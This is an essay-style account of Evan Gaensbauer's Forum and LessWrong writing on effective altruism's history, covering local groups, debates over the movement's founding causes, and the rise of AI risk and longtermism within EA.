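# Evan Gaensbauer's writing on the history of the effective altruism community

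## Who is Evan Gaensbauer, and what has he written about effective altruism's past?

Evan Gaensbauer is a long-time participant in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of helping others that do the most good. He helped run groups in Vancouver, Canada, and online for about a decade, and he has written about the movement since the mid-2010s, mostly on its own discussion sites. He has disclosed no senior role at a large EA organisation. He writes from the perspective of a local organiser who joined early and got to know many people.

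### Effective altruism, the rationalists and the EA Forum

The ideas behind EA are older than its central organisations, which date from the 2000s and 2010s. The EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* goes back to the philosopher Peter Singer's 1972 essay "Famine, Affluence and Morality", which argued that people in rich countries ought to give far more than they do to people in desperate need abroad. Jacy Anthis, in *Some Early History of Effective Altruism*, lists several groups that fed into the movement. One was Felicifia, a utilitarian discussion board that opened in 2008. Another formed in Oxford, where the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can (2009), whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charity, and 80,000 Hours (2011), which gives career advice. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) became the umbrella organisation for both and runs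 much of the movement's shared infrastructure.

People in EA disagree about which cause area, or field of problems, deserves the most money and work. Cause areas include global poverty, animal welfare and existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. AI risk, the danger that advanced AI systems cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, falls under existential risk.

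Many people in EA also belong to the rationalist community, which gathered around the website LessWrong to study clearer thinking. Many rationalists worried early about advanced AI. The encyclopaedia article *Rationalist community* lists EA among the community's common interests and describes the community's borders as blurry. In *Excessive Navel Gazing*, a report to the mailing list of Vancouver's LessWrong meetup, Gaensbauer (2014) recalled that a friend introduced him to LessWrong in 2011 and that he started attending the meetup regularly in late 2012. He soon became one of its organisers. By 2014 the LessWrong group met less often when a meeting would clash with one of the local EA group's, because some people went to both.

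Most of his writing on EA is on the EA Forum, the movement's main public discussion site. It opened in 2014 with material from a group blog that had run since 2012, and moved to new software, with a dedicated team, in 2018. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score, called "karma", roughly indicates how well readers received a piece. CEA supports the site, so when Gaensbauer criticises CEA, he usually does so on its own platform.

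### His role and declared interests

On 16 January 2023, Gaensbauer published a statement of his interests in *Evan_Gaensbauer's Quick takes* (2022), his running thread of short notes. FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of EA's largest donors, had collapsed two months earlier, and he was planning to write about the EA community. He wrote that he had organised local and online groups for a decade. In 2018 he received an Effective Altruism Grant from CEA, under a programme that CEA later closed. That year he also worked part-time for a couple of months as a contract researcher for the Foundational Research Institute, a project of the Effective Altruism Foundation that has since been replaced by the Center on Long-Term Risk. He had also nominally been a board member of a new EA organisation for a few months, but it no longer exists.

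He added that he had never signed a non-disclosure agreement with an EA organisation and was not looking for a job in most parts of the movement. In a note the next day, he said some of this might change, though he did not expect it to within a year. His claim to have "zero conflicts of interest" seems too strong, because in the same statement he mentioned many personal friends who work at EA organisations or with their support, and granted that people might call those friendships informal conflicts. His financial ties, one grant and one short contract that were both about five years old by then, look minor. The friendships probably matter more to how one reads him, since much of his information comes from those friends.

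In a comment from around 2023, Gaensbauer described himself as the "go-to administrator" of Dank EA Memes, a Facebook group for jokes about the movement. He also jokes in his Forum writing, sometimes in such a deadpan way that readers could miss it.

Gaensbauer stopped working as an organiser in 2023, the same year as the disclosure, so anything he wrote earlier about how to build the movement was written while he was still trying to build it. He mentioned stopping in a comment on a podcast in which a former member regretted having promoted EA. He wrote that he had stopped organising "last year" because he was not confident about helping the movement to grow further, though he still took part in it and considered himself an effective altruist. The comment is undated, but his profile lists comments in date order, and this one falls between a note of 12 October 2024 and a comment, evidently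 from December, that refers to something he had posted the month before, on 3 November. "Last year" was therefore 2023.

### What he has written

Gaensbauer discusses the history of effective altruism in pieces he wrote to recruit visitors, complain about a fund, or get a book updated. None of these pieces is a connected history.

Gaensbauer's local reports come closest to record-keeping. He followed the 2014 report with *Why You Should Visit Vancouver* (2016), which invites other effective altruists to the city and describes its EA scene, and with a 2019 update on how that scene had thinned out. He also wrote a description of the wider movement in 2015. Sometime before spring 2024, he linked to a Google Doc he had begun on the origins of Vancouver's EA and rationalist groups. Judging by its stated subject, the document is a history, but it is limited to one city, and he presented it as something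 he had only started.

His best-received Forum posts are arguments about how the movement is run. In *The EA Community and Long-Term Future Funds Lack Transparency and Accountability* (2018), he criticised the managers of two donation funds. The following spring, *Neglected Goals for Local EA Groups* (2019) argued that the movement counted too few of the things local groups produce. It also noted that the movement's leading organisations had stopped favouring "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate). *EA Still Needs an Updated and Representative Introductory Guidebook* (2019) opens with a short history of the movement's introductory books. In *The Culture of Fear in Effective Altruism Is Much Worse than Commonly Recognized* (2022), he wrote that people in EA had come to fear one another and the community itself.

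"Setting the Record Straight on Effective Altruism as a Paradigm" is about what EA believes, though its title sounds like a history. It is one of three sequences (linked series of posts) on Gaensbauer's profile; of the others, one deals with religion and the other with wild animal welfare. The opening post, *It's Time to Fix How Effective Altruism Is Perceived* (2022), responds to a list the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had just published of 21 assumptions that he took to underlie EA. Gaensbauer thought that few if any of them were false but that the analysis was imprecise. He proposed to go through them, along with other supposed norms of the movement, and say where each was right and where EA ought to change. The movement's past comes up only in his complaint that people inside and outside it had misunderstood it for over a decade.

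On LessWrong, Gaensbauer asked in May 2019 whether the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, was always meant to be separate from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk organisation. The question got 7 points and three comments. In July 2022 he posted a follow-up to an older essay about the Berkeley rationalists and everybody else. His February 2022 question about helping community members from Ukraine who were making refugee claims drew more attention than either, with 52 points.

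The scores of the pieces that bear most on EA's past are these:

| Date | Piece | Site | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2018 | Post on the two funds | EA Forum | 73 |
| March 2019 | Post on local groups | EA Forum | 35 |
| May 2019 | Post on introductory books | EA Forum | 34 |
| February 2022 | Post on the culture of fear | EA Forum | 30 |
| July 2022 | Follow-up on the Berkeley community | LessWrong | 21 |
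| July 2022 | Opening post of the sequence | EA Forum | 10 |
| January 2023 | Quick take on who governed EA | EA Forum | 8 |
| October 2024 | Quick take on the Bay Area's influence | EA Forum | 9 |

Most of Gaensbauer's later Forum posts drew little attention. Between May 2022 and January 2025 he posted ten questions to other readers, three links to material elsewhere and seven ordinary posts. Eight of these twenty items date from July 2022, and eleven of the twenty scored 8 or less. In the highest-scoring one, at 41, he asked how employers outside EA regard experience at EA organisations. The lowest-scoring, at −8, was a link to a philosopher's criticism of the blogger Scott Alexander. Despite its low score, that link drew 26 comments, more than any of the other items.

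Most of his writing is comments, some of them longer than his posts. By 2025, his profile listed 866 comments and a total karma of 2,386. One of his high-ranking comments consists entirely of dialogue from the film *Schindler's List*, which suggests that votes aren't a reliable measure of historical accuracy.

### Why so much of it is in quick takes

A quick take is a short note posted on the author's own page of the EA Forum rather than as a full post. Gaensbauer's thread of quick takes goes back to March 2022 and includes several of his broadest statements about the movement's past, along with unrelated notes such as a birthday greeting and a complaint about the Forum's mobile site.

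In January 2023 he posted a note there saying that the movement had not taken whistleblowers seriously enough, and a reader, Wil Perkins, asked why he wasn't making these notes into top-level posts. Gaensbauer first replied that he had not had time to add links and details or to deal with the questions he would get, and that he had begun using the thread for "stubs or snippets" of later posts. The next day he explained that he had been on his phone and had mistaken which note Perkins meant. His other reason for not writing full posts was that he wanted at least some people in EA to see these thoughts, but was not ready "to contend with the feedback and potential controversy" that full posts would provoke.

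Gaensbauer had raised this worry eleven months earlier, in the post on the culture of fear, where he wrote that this fear was the only thing stopping him from writing many articles he had long wanted to write about improving EA. A reader with the username D0TheMath told him to write them anyway and offered a $10 bet that, unless the arguments were bad, each would have a score of zero or better after a week. The votes on the twenty items listed above mostly support D0TheMath's view, since only the link about Scott Alexander ended up below zero. But scores don't measure the hostility and hassle Gaensbauer had complained of, and it is not clear whether he ever posted the articles he was holding back.

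Gaensbauer mostly did not follow up his rough versions with full ones. When he declared his interests, he expected to write about the community's dynamics, including CEA, over the coming months. His Forum list for the rest of 2023 shows one question about what the movement "sucks at", one post on China and AI, and one on public attitudes to existential risk. His October 2024 note on the Bay Area began as a section of a longer post he was drafting, but that post does not appear in his list through January 2025.

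### Testimony, and its corrections

In all of this, Gaensbauer writes as a participant, recording what he saw, what friends told him and what he concluded, generally without citations. He can be open about the limits of this evidence. For the 2014 meetup report, he counted the members of two online groups and checked the names against his memory of his own and other organisers' contacts. He said the numbers came from his own perspective and that he hoped others would supply information to "falsify, or complement" them. The next day another organiser, Andrew McKnight, called the summary great and corrected some details about two neighbouring groups, including which of them had run certain meetups.

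Gaensbauer also fixed two mistakes that readers pointed out in the 2019 post on introductory books and its comments. One reader found that a link meant for an article on climate change led to a different post, and another noticed that Gaensbauer had written "less work" in a comment where the argument needed "more work".

Some errors in Gaensbauer's writing remain uncorrected. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the two funds he had criticised the year before, recommended 23 grants worth $923,150. In a long, favourable comment, Gaensbauer estimated that 20 of them, worth $673,150 or about 73% of the money, had gone to recipients whom individual donors and larger grantmakers would have missed. Later in the same comment he values those 20 grants at $723,150, but still gives the share as 73%. Only the first figure matches that percentage, so the second is wrong, but the error doesn't change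 his conclusion.

A more serious case is a January 2023 quick take about who sat on CEA's board between 2016 and 2020, years for which CEA acknowledges a pattern of mistakes. Gaensbauer wrongly named Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, as a member and misidentified the CEA board he was describing. He had said in the note that he would check it with CEA. A CEA staff member corrected him, and within a day he replaced Karnofsky with Toby Ord, recorded both errors and apologised. The corrected sentence still refers to "two of the only three members" of the board but names all three, Nick Beckstead, Toby Ord and William MacAskill.

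## How did he describe the early movement, its online forums and its local groups?

Much of Gaensbauer's writing about the early movement concerns how people joined it and how its members treated newcomers.

### Joining through blogs and meetups

In Vancouver, the LessWrong meetup and the EA group shared enough people that their meetings competed for attendees. About a decade after reporting on that meetup, Gaensbauer passed on a similar story from Seattle. In his response to the podcast whose guest, Elizabeth, regretted having promoted EA, he quoted her on how she first got involved. She had long read Scott Alexander's blog, so she vaguely knew the term "effective altruist". Then she met one of the two co-founders of Seattle's EA group on the dating site OkCupid, and he invited her to its meetings, which were just getting started.

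Gaensbauer commented that Alexander may still be drawing more people into EA than almost any other writer. He gave no numbers, and Elizabeth's story only partly supports him, because she had learned a name from the blog but went to a meeting after someone personally invited her.

Organisers in other places were also writing down what their groups had done. On 2 July 2015, Michael Dickens posted "Stanford EA History and Lessons Learned" on the EA Forum. In the list of posts that accompanies *Effective Altruism Policy Analytics Update*, his piece has 25 points, more than any of the posts near it, while a notice for a Bay Area event with the charity evaluator GiveWell has none. So there was some interest in local history on the Forum. Gaensbauer had sent his own account of Vancouver to the city's meetup mailing list the year before. The people best able to correct it could read it there, but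 few organisers elsewhere would have seen it.

A comment in *Open Thread 2*, an early general discussion on the Forum, describes the central organisations as reassuring the public that people could be effective altruists while still being "totally normal", without sacrificing anything major they wanted out of life. The commenter thought that Giving What We Can, 80,000 Hours and The Life You Can Save, a charity built around Peter Singer's book of that name, all existed to spread this message. The comment says CEA had incubated all three, which is wrong for at least Giving What We Can, since it is older than CEA. It also says CEA was starting a project called Effective Altruism Outreach, under Niel Bowerman, to build the movement and steer its public image.

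### Manners on the Forum

The Forum was small but growing. Ryan Carey, who helped run it, reported in *July Open Thread* (2015) that the previous month had been its busiest, with over 14,000 visits from a smaller number of readers. In the same post he announced that Giving What We Can had reached its fundraising target of £150,000 and that Open Philanthropy was hiring people to lead its grantmaking in factory farming and biosecurity.

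On 16 June 2015 Gaensbauer posted a "Summer Welcome Thread" to bring new people into the conversation by giving them a place to say hello. His thread has 2 points and six comments in the list of posts shown with *Meetup : .impact workathon*, a notice for a volunteer work session in Toronto. Four days later Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, opened a thread for questions about careers, which drew 94 comments. The comparison is a bit unfair because Todd was offering advice that people wanted, but it suggests that newcomers turned up more readily when they had something specific to ask.

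He had also thought about how the site's voting system might put people off. In one early discussion a user asked whether harsh downvoting would make the Forum less welcoming to new people. Carey replied that about 95% of votes appeared to be upvotes. Gaensbauer answered by comparing three sites:

- **Reddit:** manners depended on the subreddit (a forum within the site), and some were as rude as anywhere on the internet.
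- **LessWrong:** people voted on whether a contribution raised or lowered the level of discussion. He was an active user there and seldom downvoted.
- **EA Forum:** the buttons at the time carried the labels "I found this useful" and "I didn't find this useful", and he tried to take them literally. He upvoted comments that gave him new information or a new way to frame a subject. If he learned nothing from a comment he left it alone, because a downvote would imply that something was wrong with it.

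Gaensbauer found online communities with voting systems less friendly than he would like, and he presented his own voting habits as a small correction. He called himself "liberal with upvotes, and conservative with downvotes". He thought he would downvote only what actively harmed people's understanding, and he hoped to do so whether or not he agreed with the writer.

Other users in that discussion felt more strongly. Robert Wiblin and Michelle Hutchinson, who both worked for the Oxford organisations, said that downvotes demoralised them. Hutchinson especially disliked getting them without explanation after she had answered questions carefully. Austen Forrester refused to vote at all, and predicted that people would become too scared of low scores to write anything original. Gaensbauer made a related complaint in his 2022 post on the culture of fear, but by then he was much more worried about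 how people in the movement treated each other generally than about voting.

In a later comment, Gaensbauer wrote that wealthy effective altruist donors had said they almost always tended to avoid the Forum, although their relations with the movement had stayed fairly stable. If he is right, a history based on Forum threads will include plenty about organisers and students but very little about the movement's wealthy donors.

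### The open letter to Ben Kuhn

Gaensbauer's fullest defence of the community is an open letter to Ben Kuhn, an effective altruist who blogged about the movement. Some online debates had left Kuhn discouraged about the community and its treatment of newcomers. Gaensbauer wrote that other people shared this pessimism or at least didn't dispute it, but he strongly disagreed. He granted that the movement needed to examine itself and that strong optimism about its self-awareness might not be justified, but he didn't think a "doom-and-gloom outlook" was justified either. He addressed the letter to the whole movement as well as to Kuhn, and asked them not to give up on the value of building a community.

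He had read Kuhn's latest post and all the comments on it, and his main argument was that about five anonymous commenters were a weak basis for pessimism about a whole movement. This seems right as a point about the membership, because five people who chose to comment are a tiny, unrepresentative sample.

This argument is less convincing as an answer to a worry about newcomers. People new to an online community meet whoever replies to them, and a few persistent commenters, who may be unlike the average member, can write a large share of the replies. So Kuhn could be right that many newcomers had a bad time even if Gaensbauer was right that most effective altruists were friendly.

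Another reply to the letter was that small disasters often precede large ones. That is true of many kinds of accident, but it doesn't tell Kuhn how likely a small disaster is to lead to a large one. Few might do so, even if nearly every large disaster follows small ones. To support the reply, someone would have to show that the unpleasant threads had a cause likely to produce something worse, such as a habit among established members of tolerating hostility.

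Gaensbauer asked readers not to reopen the debates that had upset Kuhn. He had written the letter because people kept misrepresenting each other in arguments, and he didn't want to start another. His request was a reasonable way to keep the peace, but it also ruled out the most relevant evidence, because whether those commenters were outliers depends on what they wrote and how everyone else responded.

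By 2023, when he stopped organising, he had moved somewhat closer to Kuhn's position, but he still took part because of what he considered the movement's redeeming qualities.

### Where the founding causes came from

The movement started out with three main cause areas: global poverty, animal welfare and existential risk. People in EA have disagreed about whether this list was a historical accident, and the LessWrong essay *Effective Altruism as Global Catastrophe Mitigation* quotes both sides at length.

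In May 2016, the blogger Ozy Brennan thought that much of the movement's focus on global poverty, animal welfare and existential risk was accidental. Brennan considered global poverty the least accidental of the three, because if Singer's "Famine, Affluence and Morality" had not persuaded people to help abroad, Peter Unger or someone else with similar ideas would have. Animal welfare became a focus because Singer had also written *Animal Liberation*, one of the founding books of the animal rights movement, and had brought many of its readers with him. Brennan attributed the focus on existential risk solely to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI risk researcher whose essays gave rise to LessWrong.

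It bothered Brennan that the movement had started with global poverty and added the favourite causes of its most successful recruiters, since this was not a way to find out what it had missed. Politics was the most obvious gap, since EA had little to offer between "buy bed nets" and "literally build God". Brennan was more interested in the possibility that effective altruists might be overlooking some beings themselves, since in all three causes they were speaking up for beings whom people commonly overlook (the global poor, animals, and people who don't yet exist).

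Michelle Hutchinson, by then writing as a member of CEA's staff, thought there probably weren't. She acknowledged that the causes had started from historical precedent, but argued that they also divide up everyone whose well-being could matter: people alive now, non-human animals, and conscious beings in the future. Under this scheme, structural change is one way of relieving poverty rather than a separate cause, and protecting biodiversity for its own sake falls outside EA because it improves nobody's well-being.

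She pointed out a discouraging consequence of her argument. Some of the movement's most important insights had come from noticing a neglected group of beneficiaries. If no neglected groups are left to notice, later progress has to come from finding new interventions, which is harder and will probably bring smaller gains.

Brennan mostly explains how the causes got into the movement, while Hutchinson mostly explains how someone could defend them afterwards. A scheme with a place for every beneficiary would have had room for almost any causes the founders brought. If the early members had cared most about prisons or mental illness, those would have fitted under "people alive now" as well as malaria does. The essay comes close to saying this when it describes the scheme as one that "conveniently justifies" the existing causes without addressing why the list hadn't grown. It also adds a fourth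 area, "meta" work, which covers organisations that evaluate charities or help the movement grow.

The essay then offers its own explanation, borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom had defined a global catastrophe as serious harm on a global scale, which includes an event that kills 10 million people but not one that kills 10,000. He noted that some such catastrophes were already happening, with infectious disease killing about 15 million people a year. The essay combines this with Hutchinson's groups, so that factory farming also counts as a catastrophe, and concludes that Bostrom's framework predicted everything EA had focused on.

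That claim is too strong. The same passage from Bostrom lists heart and circulatory disease, at 18 million deaths a year, and cancer, at 8 million, and neither was among EA's founding causes. A definition that covers most of the world's biggest problems will include the three that EA chose, but it can't explain why EA chose them. Brennan's version, in which a few persuasive people brought their existing concerns with them, explains that choice better.

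In his own remarks on the movement's origins, Gaensbauer gave more weight to groups of people than Brennan did. He wrote in an October 2024 note on the Bay Area that users of LessWrong and similar sites had jointly worked out an early form of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. They did this in the 2000s, before EA existed. He was objecting to people who credit or blame the Bay Area for what EA has become. He considered this provincial because the subculture they have in mind was never limited to one place. He himself found LessWrong from Vancouver, through a friend.

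His example doesn't fit his date very well, though. LessWrong opened in 2009, so it existed for less than a year of the decade he describes. Felicifia, which Anthis includes among the four communities that converged to form EA, had opened the year before. Anthis's account supports Gaensbauer's view that the movement's early ideas were developed jointly, and it also shows that the early online movement extended beyond LessWrong, the rationalist site through which Gaensbauer arrived.

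## How does he explain the rise of AI risk within effective altruism?

Gaensbauer has explained the rise of AI risk in scattered remarks, years apart. In his 2015 description of the movement, he gave most of the credit to a few thinkers and donors. In 2022 he pointed to the growth of longtermism and to a feeling that AI was becoming urgent. His October 2024 note on the Bay Area is mostly about who deserves credit or blame for longtermism. He doesn't discuss money there, so the note is less useful than the earlier pieces for explaining why AI risk in particular did so well.

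### England or California?

He wrote the 2024 note in response to a Forum user, JWS, who had adopted the label "anti-Bay Area EA". Gaensbauer understood "Bay Area EA" to mean the rationalists, longtermism and Silicon Valley's start-up culture, along with the stereotypes about them, some of which he thought were accurate. He granted that more users of the early forums may have lived in California than anywhere else, but he thought people in England had done much of the work of turning those users' ideas into today's longtermism.

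Gaensbauer mainly cited who had done what. The Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill "mostly coined" the word "longtermism" and wrote entire books about it. Neither Eliezer Yudkowsky nor anyone else at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) or the Center for Applied Rationality did. The people who spent a decade trying to make longtermism respectable in European academia and politics worked at two Oxford research centres, the Global Priorities Institute and Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. Gaensbauer concluded that EA was "an Anglo-American movement and philosophy", and that there was no point in being for or against its Bay Area version.

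He is right about the word "longtermism", which MacAskill and Ord came up with around 2017. Their books on the subject, Ord's *The Precipice* and MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future*, followed in 2020 and 2022. But neither the word nor the books can explain how AI risk got into the movement, because effective altruists were already donating to MIRI in 2014. At most, the word and the books helped an existing concern to spread.

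The order of events is also more complicated than he suggests. In 2003, Bostrom published his argument about "astronomical waste", the enormous value lost if humanity settles space late or never. The Future of Humanity Institute opened in 2005, four years before LessWrong, and sponsored Overcoming Bias, the blog where Yudkowsky wrote many of the essays that later moved to LessWrong. Oxford academics were therefore involved from the start, which supports Gaensbauer's view that longtermism didn't come from either place alone but doesn't fit his account of forum users thinking of it first.

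Three days after he posted the note, a user called titotal replied that Bostrom, his institute colleague Anders Sandberg and Yudkowsky had all been on the same "extropian" mailing list. The extropians were futurists who hoped technology would free people from ageing and other human limits. Titotal wrote that the three men had collaborated for decades, so the distinction was perhaps not exactly geographic but "a very tiny cultural one".

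This reply is a problem for Gaensbauer's argument even though it agrees with him about geography. He used Bostrom and Sandberg as examples of people outside the Bay Area who had built longtermism. If they belonged to the same small circle as Yudkowsky, their living in England doesn't show that the idea had broad or independent support. Someone who calls themselves "anti-Bay Area" may be objecting to that circle and its habits of thought, in which case pointing out that some of its members live in Oxford doesn't answer the objection.

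An idea may also have started somewhere other than where its supporters now have influence. Gaensbauer himself had given the Bay Area a large role two years earlier.

### Longtermism and urgency

In *Changes in Community Dynamics*, his July 2022 LessWrong post, Gaensbauer revisited a 2018 piece he had written about rationalists elsewhere losing members to Berkeley. He had changed his mind about much of it. He was no longer organising a rationalist group and said he knew less about how people outside the Bay Area felt. His impression was that effective altruists from around the world now accounted for most of the migration, since their movement was much bigger and growing much faster than the rationalist community.

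He thought the greatest change was the growth of longtermism within EA. It had brought effective altruists closer to rationalists in how highly they prioritized AI risk, which increased the overlap between the two communities. He also thought people in both communities had come to see AI alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems do what people want, as more urgent, and he considered this the other big change. That April, Gaensbauer had asked on LessWrong what numbers people had in mind for the "super-short" timelines to artificial general intelligence that were alarming so many longtermists.

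These two causes partly compete. Longtermism gives someone a reason to work on AI risk even if they think dangerous systems are a century away, because so many future lives depend on the outcome. Someone who expects such systems within ten or twenty years doesn't need that argument, because they can worry about AI for the sake of people already alive. So as AI comes to seem more urgent, longtermism explains less of people's concern about it.

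Some people may also have become longtermists because they were worried about AI and wanted a general argument for what they already believed. Gaensbauer only considers whether longtermism led people to worry about AI. Someone could check this by asking members which view they adopted first, but his post relies on his impressions of the two communities.

His account of the Bay Area's pull is more convincing. He thought both communities would, in principle, be better off spread over more places. But the companies developing advanced AI were heavily concentrated in the Bay Area, and reorganising a worldwide community would take effort away from alignment. He saw a growing consensus that reorganising wasn't worth it, and he was coming round to that view, though probably with less confidence than many others.

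He worried about how this would affect the places people left. Successful organisers were increasingly likely to get jobs at major organisations in the Bay Area or another hub such as Oxford, and CEA was advertising such moves as a reason to apply for its community-building grants. But the hubs depended on local groups to find new people, and that supply could run out if too many groups lost their organisers at once.

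A commenter in Philadelphia had made a similar argument for staying put but was starting to doubt it, unsure that the few people there with ambitious projects did much for everyone else in the city. If such people typically don't, their moving to a hub hurts the local group less than Gaensbauer feared. But he worried specifically about losing the organisers, and a group can easily collapse without them even if its other members never got much out of the ambitious projects.

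The 2022 post is in some tension with the 2024 note. If the companies, the jobs and many of the organisers are ending up in one region, people unhappy with that region's influence have something real to object to, even if Oxford philosophers named the philosophy behind it.

### A few thinkers and a few donors

In a 2015 description of the movement, Gaensbauer wrote that machine intelligence got so much more attention than any other existential risk that it had become "somewhat of a cause in its own right". He traced this to Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) was the best-known work on the subject, and to Yudkowsky. He estimated that hundreds of people dedicated to EA had first heard of it through LessWrong. Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Yudkowsky's in Berkeley were already working closely together.

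The donors he listed were nearly all from the technology industry:

- **Elon Musk** had given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark had co-founded, for research on making AI safe. The institute had already passed on over $7 million of it.
- **Peter Thiel** had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to MIRI and the Center for Applied Rationality.
- **Jaan Tallinn**, a co-founder of Skype, had given hundreds of thousands each to those two organisations and to CEA. He had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and a centre at Cambridge that studies existential risk.

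With amounts this small, one enthusiastic billionaire could transform the field. By October 2023, Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million to prevent harms from future AI models, according to Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*. That is 33 times the size of Musk's gift. The total covers several years and doesn't show how AI compared with global health or animal welfare in Open Philanthropy's giving, but it is far more than the whole field had in 2015. Gaensbauer left this money out of the 2024 note, although he had posted on LessWrong at the end of 2021 about the growing resources available to EA and longtermism.

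In a comment on xAI, the company Musk founded in 2023, Gaensbauer said that Musk had arguably done more than any other philanthropist to make AI safety what it was, except perhaps Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy's grants. This is generous to Musk if it counts only grants to safety research, but makes more sense if it includes his publicity for the cause and his early backing of OpenAI, which Gaensbauer thought might not have existed without him.

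OpenAI was also his main example of what had gone wrong. He recalled that some people had misgivings about it even as it was being founded, and wrote that it was now commonly seen as "the biggest failure in the history of AI safety". He thought every lab trying to build artificial general intelligence had followed the same pattern in recent years. Each lab's founders and backers said they wanted to avoid a race, and some of its early research was useful for safety. But the lab then joined the race, and its systems' capabilities advanced faster than alignment research. He had seen many people say this of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and he saw no reason to expect xAI to be different.

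If he is right, worry about AI helped start some of the companies that people in the movement now worry about. This is hard to test, because other people might have built similar companies at around the same time anyway. He allowed for some uncertainty about Musk, whose influence he called "volatile" and expected to be mixed.

In another comment, Gaensbauer discussed "weirdness points", a term people in EA sometimes use for the idea that a movement can hold only so many strange views before outsiders stop taking it seriously. He thought a movement could gain more of these points, especially when supporters of a strange cause became very rich and gave it tens of millions of dollars. This suggests that donors can help a movement be taken seriously as well as fund its work. He didn't name a cause, but AI risk fits the description well. He also warned that a movement could still spend its points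 too fast.

### Was there a "pivot"?

Other people in the movement have argued about whether EA changed direction at all. In a January 2023 comment on Kaufman's post *When Did EA Start?*, Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI before joining Open Philanthropy, wrote that the common story of a recent "pivot to longtermism" seemed mostly wrong to him, or at least that the change had been more partial and gradual than people often said. He pointed out that work on the long-term future was already a major theme at the first EA Summit in 2013, alongside global poverty, animal welfare and building the movement itself, and as he remembered it, that had been true for at least a few years before.

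Matthew Dahlhausen replied that nobody was denying this. He said people were concerned that longtermism, which had once existed "relatively equally" with the other causes, had since become much more dominant in funding and in the attention it got in introductory materials and community-building efforts.

The two are compatible, since a theme can be present from the beginning and still take over later. In the movement's 2014 survey, 77 of 813 respondents (about 9%) had donated to MIRI, the main AI risk charity listed, while 211 (about 26%) had donated to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. Sites concerned with AI risk had publicised the survey especially well, so the real gap was probably wider. These numbers are only a crude guide to what people cared about, because they count donors to two charities and leave out how much each person gave. Still, "relatively equally"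 seems to overstate AI's early position among ordinary donors, which would make the later change bigger than Dahlhausen implied.

The change has gone further since that discussion. In 2025, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping the transition to artificial general intelligence go well.

People disagreed more about why the change happened. John Maxwell thought the movement had started out fairly neutral between causes, and that longtermist causes had gradually come out ahead as people discussed which were best. He quoted Holden Karnofsky, who wrote in 2012 that reducing global catastrophic risks, especially extinction risks, seemed "a relatively high-potential cause".

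Kaufman offered a variation in which many people had always agreed that future people matter but only later saw a workable way to help them. He added that he might be projecting his own path, which he dated to 2011, 2018 and 2022.

Karnofsky, one of the movement's most influential funders, seems to have been persuaded about AI risk over several years, which partly supports Maxwell. The 2012 remark is about catastrophes in general, and Karnofsky was sceptical of MIRI's case for itself that same year. In 2016 he wrote that he had changed his mind and now took the risks from advanced AI much more seriously.

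MacAskill's case looks different. An anonymous commenter in the same discussion wrote that MacAskill was "definitely a longtermist in 2012" but didn't think he had mentioned it in *Doing Good Better*, his 2015 introduction to EA, or other public material. On this view, the movement had held these values all along, and critics were reacting to a change in what it told people. The values became much more visible once 80,000 Hours and the introductory materials were openly longtermist.

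Mollie Gleiberman, an academic critic of EA, makes a harsher version of this argument. She accuses the movement of "strategic ambiguity", presenting itself to the public and new recruits as focused on global poverty while its core members were already committed to AI and existential risk. Her charge depends on Muehlhauser being right about the early years, because there would have been little to hide if the long-term future had been a minor interest then.

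It is easier to show that the public message differed from the leaders' views than to show that anyone meant to mislead. MacAskill mentioned existential risk publicly on Felicifia and LessWrong between 2010 and 2012, though few people outside the movement would have seen it. An introductory book might also lead with malaria because the evidence is better and the case is easier to explain. To show intent, a critic would need something like records of internal discussions in which people chose the poverty message to win recruits over to AI risk later. Without that, the most likely explanation is that some leaders held these views early and said little about them to the public, while others, such as Karnofsky, changed their minds.

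Gaensbauer's remarks fit both Muehlhauser's and Dahlhausen's accounts. In the 2024 note, he says longtermism's roots predate EA, and in the 2022 post, he describes its growth within EA as the biggest recent change in the movement's relationship with the rationalists. He doesn't address the charge about messaging in either piece.

### His AI posts of 2023 and 2024

After ChatGPT made AI a subject of general debate, Gaensbauer wrote less about how AI risk had risen within the movement and more about how outsiders saw it. In 2023 he commented on a public debate in which Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark argued against Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell that advanced AI threatened humanity's existence. He found it "maddening" that LeCun and Mitchell mostly stuck to the worse arguments against the risk. He also thought Yudkowsky would come across as an extremist even if he took more moderate positions,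 because of the way he often talks.

In April 2023, Gaensbauer published a post consisting mostly of quoted comments about China and AI by Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist and long-time participant in EA. Gaensbauer thought people in the field had paid too little attention to whose values an advanced system would serve, even if someone solved the technical problem of controlling it. Miller doubted that alignment was solvable even in principle, because people's interests conflict so deeply. He also rejected the common claim that China would rush ahead if the United States slowed down.

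Two posts from January 2024 address the suspicion that effective altruists were using AI risk to gain influence. In *Catalogue of POLITICO Reports and Other Cited Articles on Effective Altruism* (2024), Gaensbauer linked to a list he had compiled of articles, mainly by the reporter Brendan Bordelon, about Open Philanthropy's and EA's influence on AI policy in Washington. POLITICO had reported, for example, that Open Philanthropy funded the salaries of fellows working in the Defense and State departments and for congressional committees.

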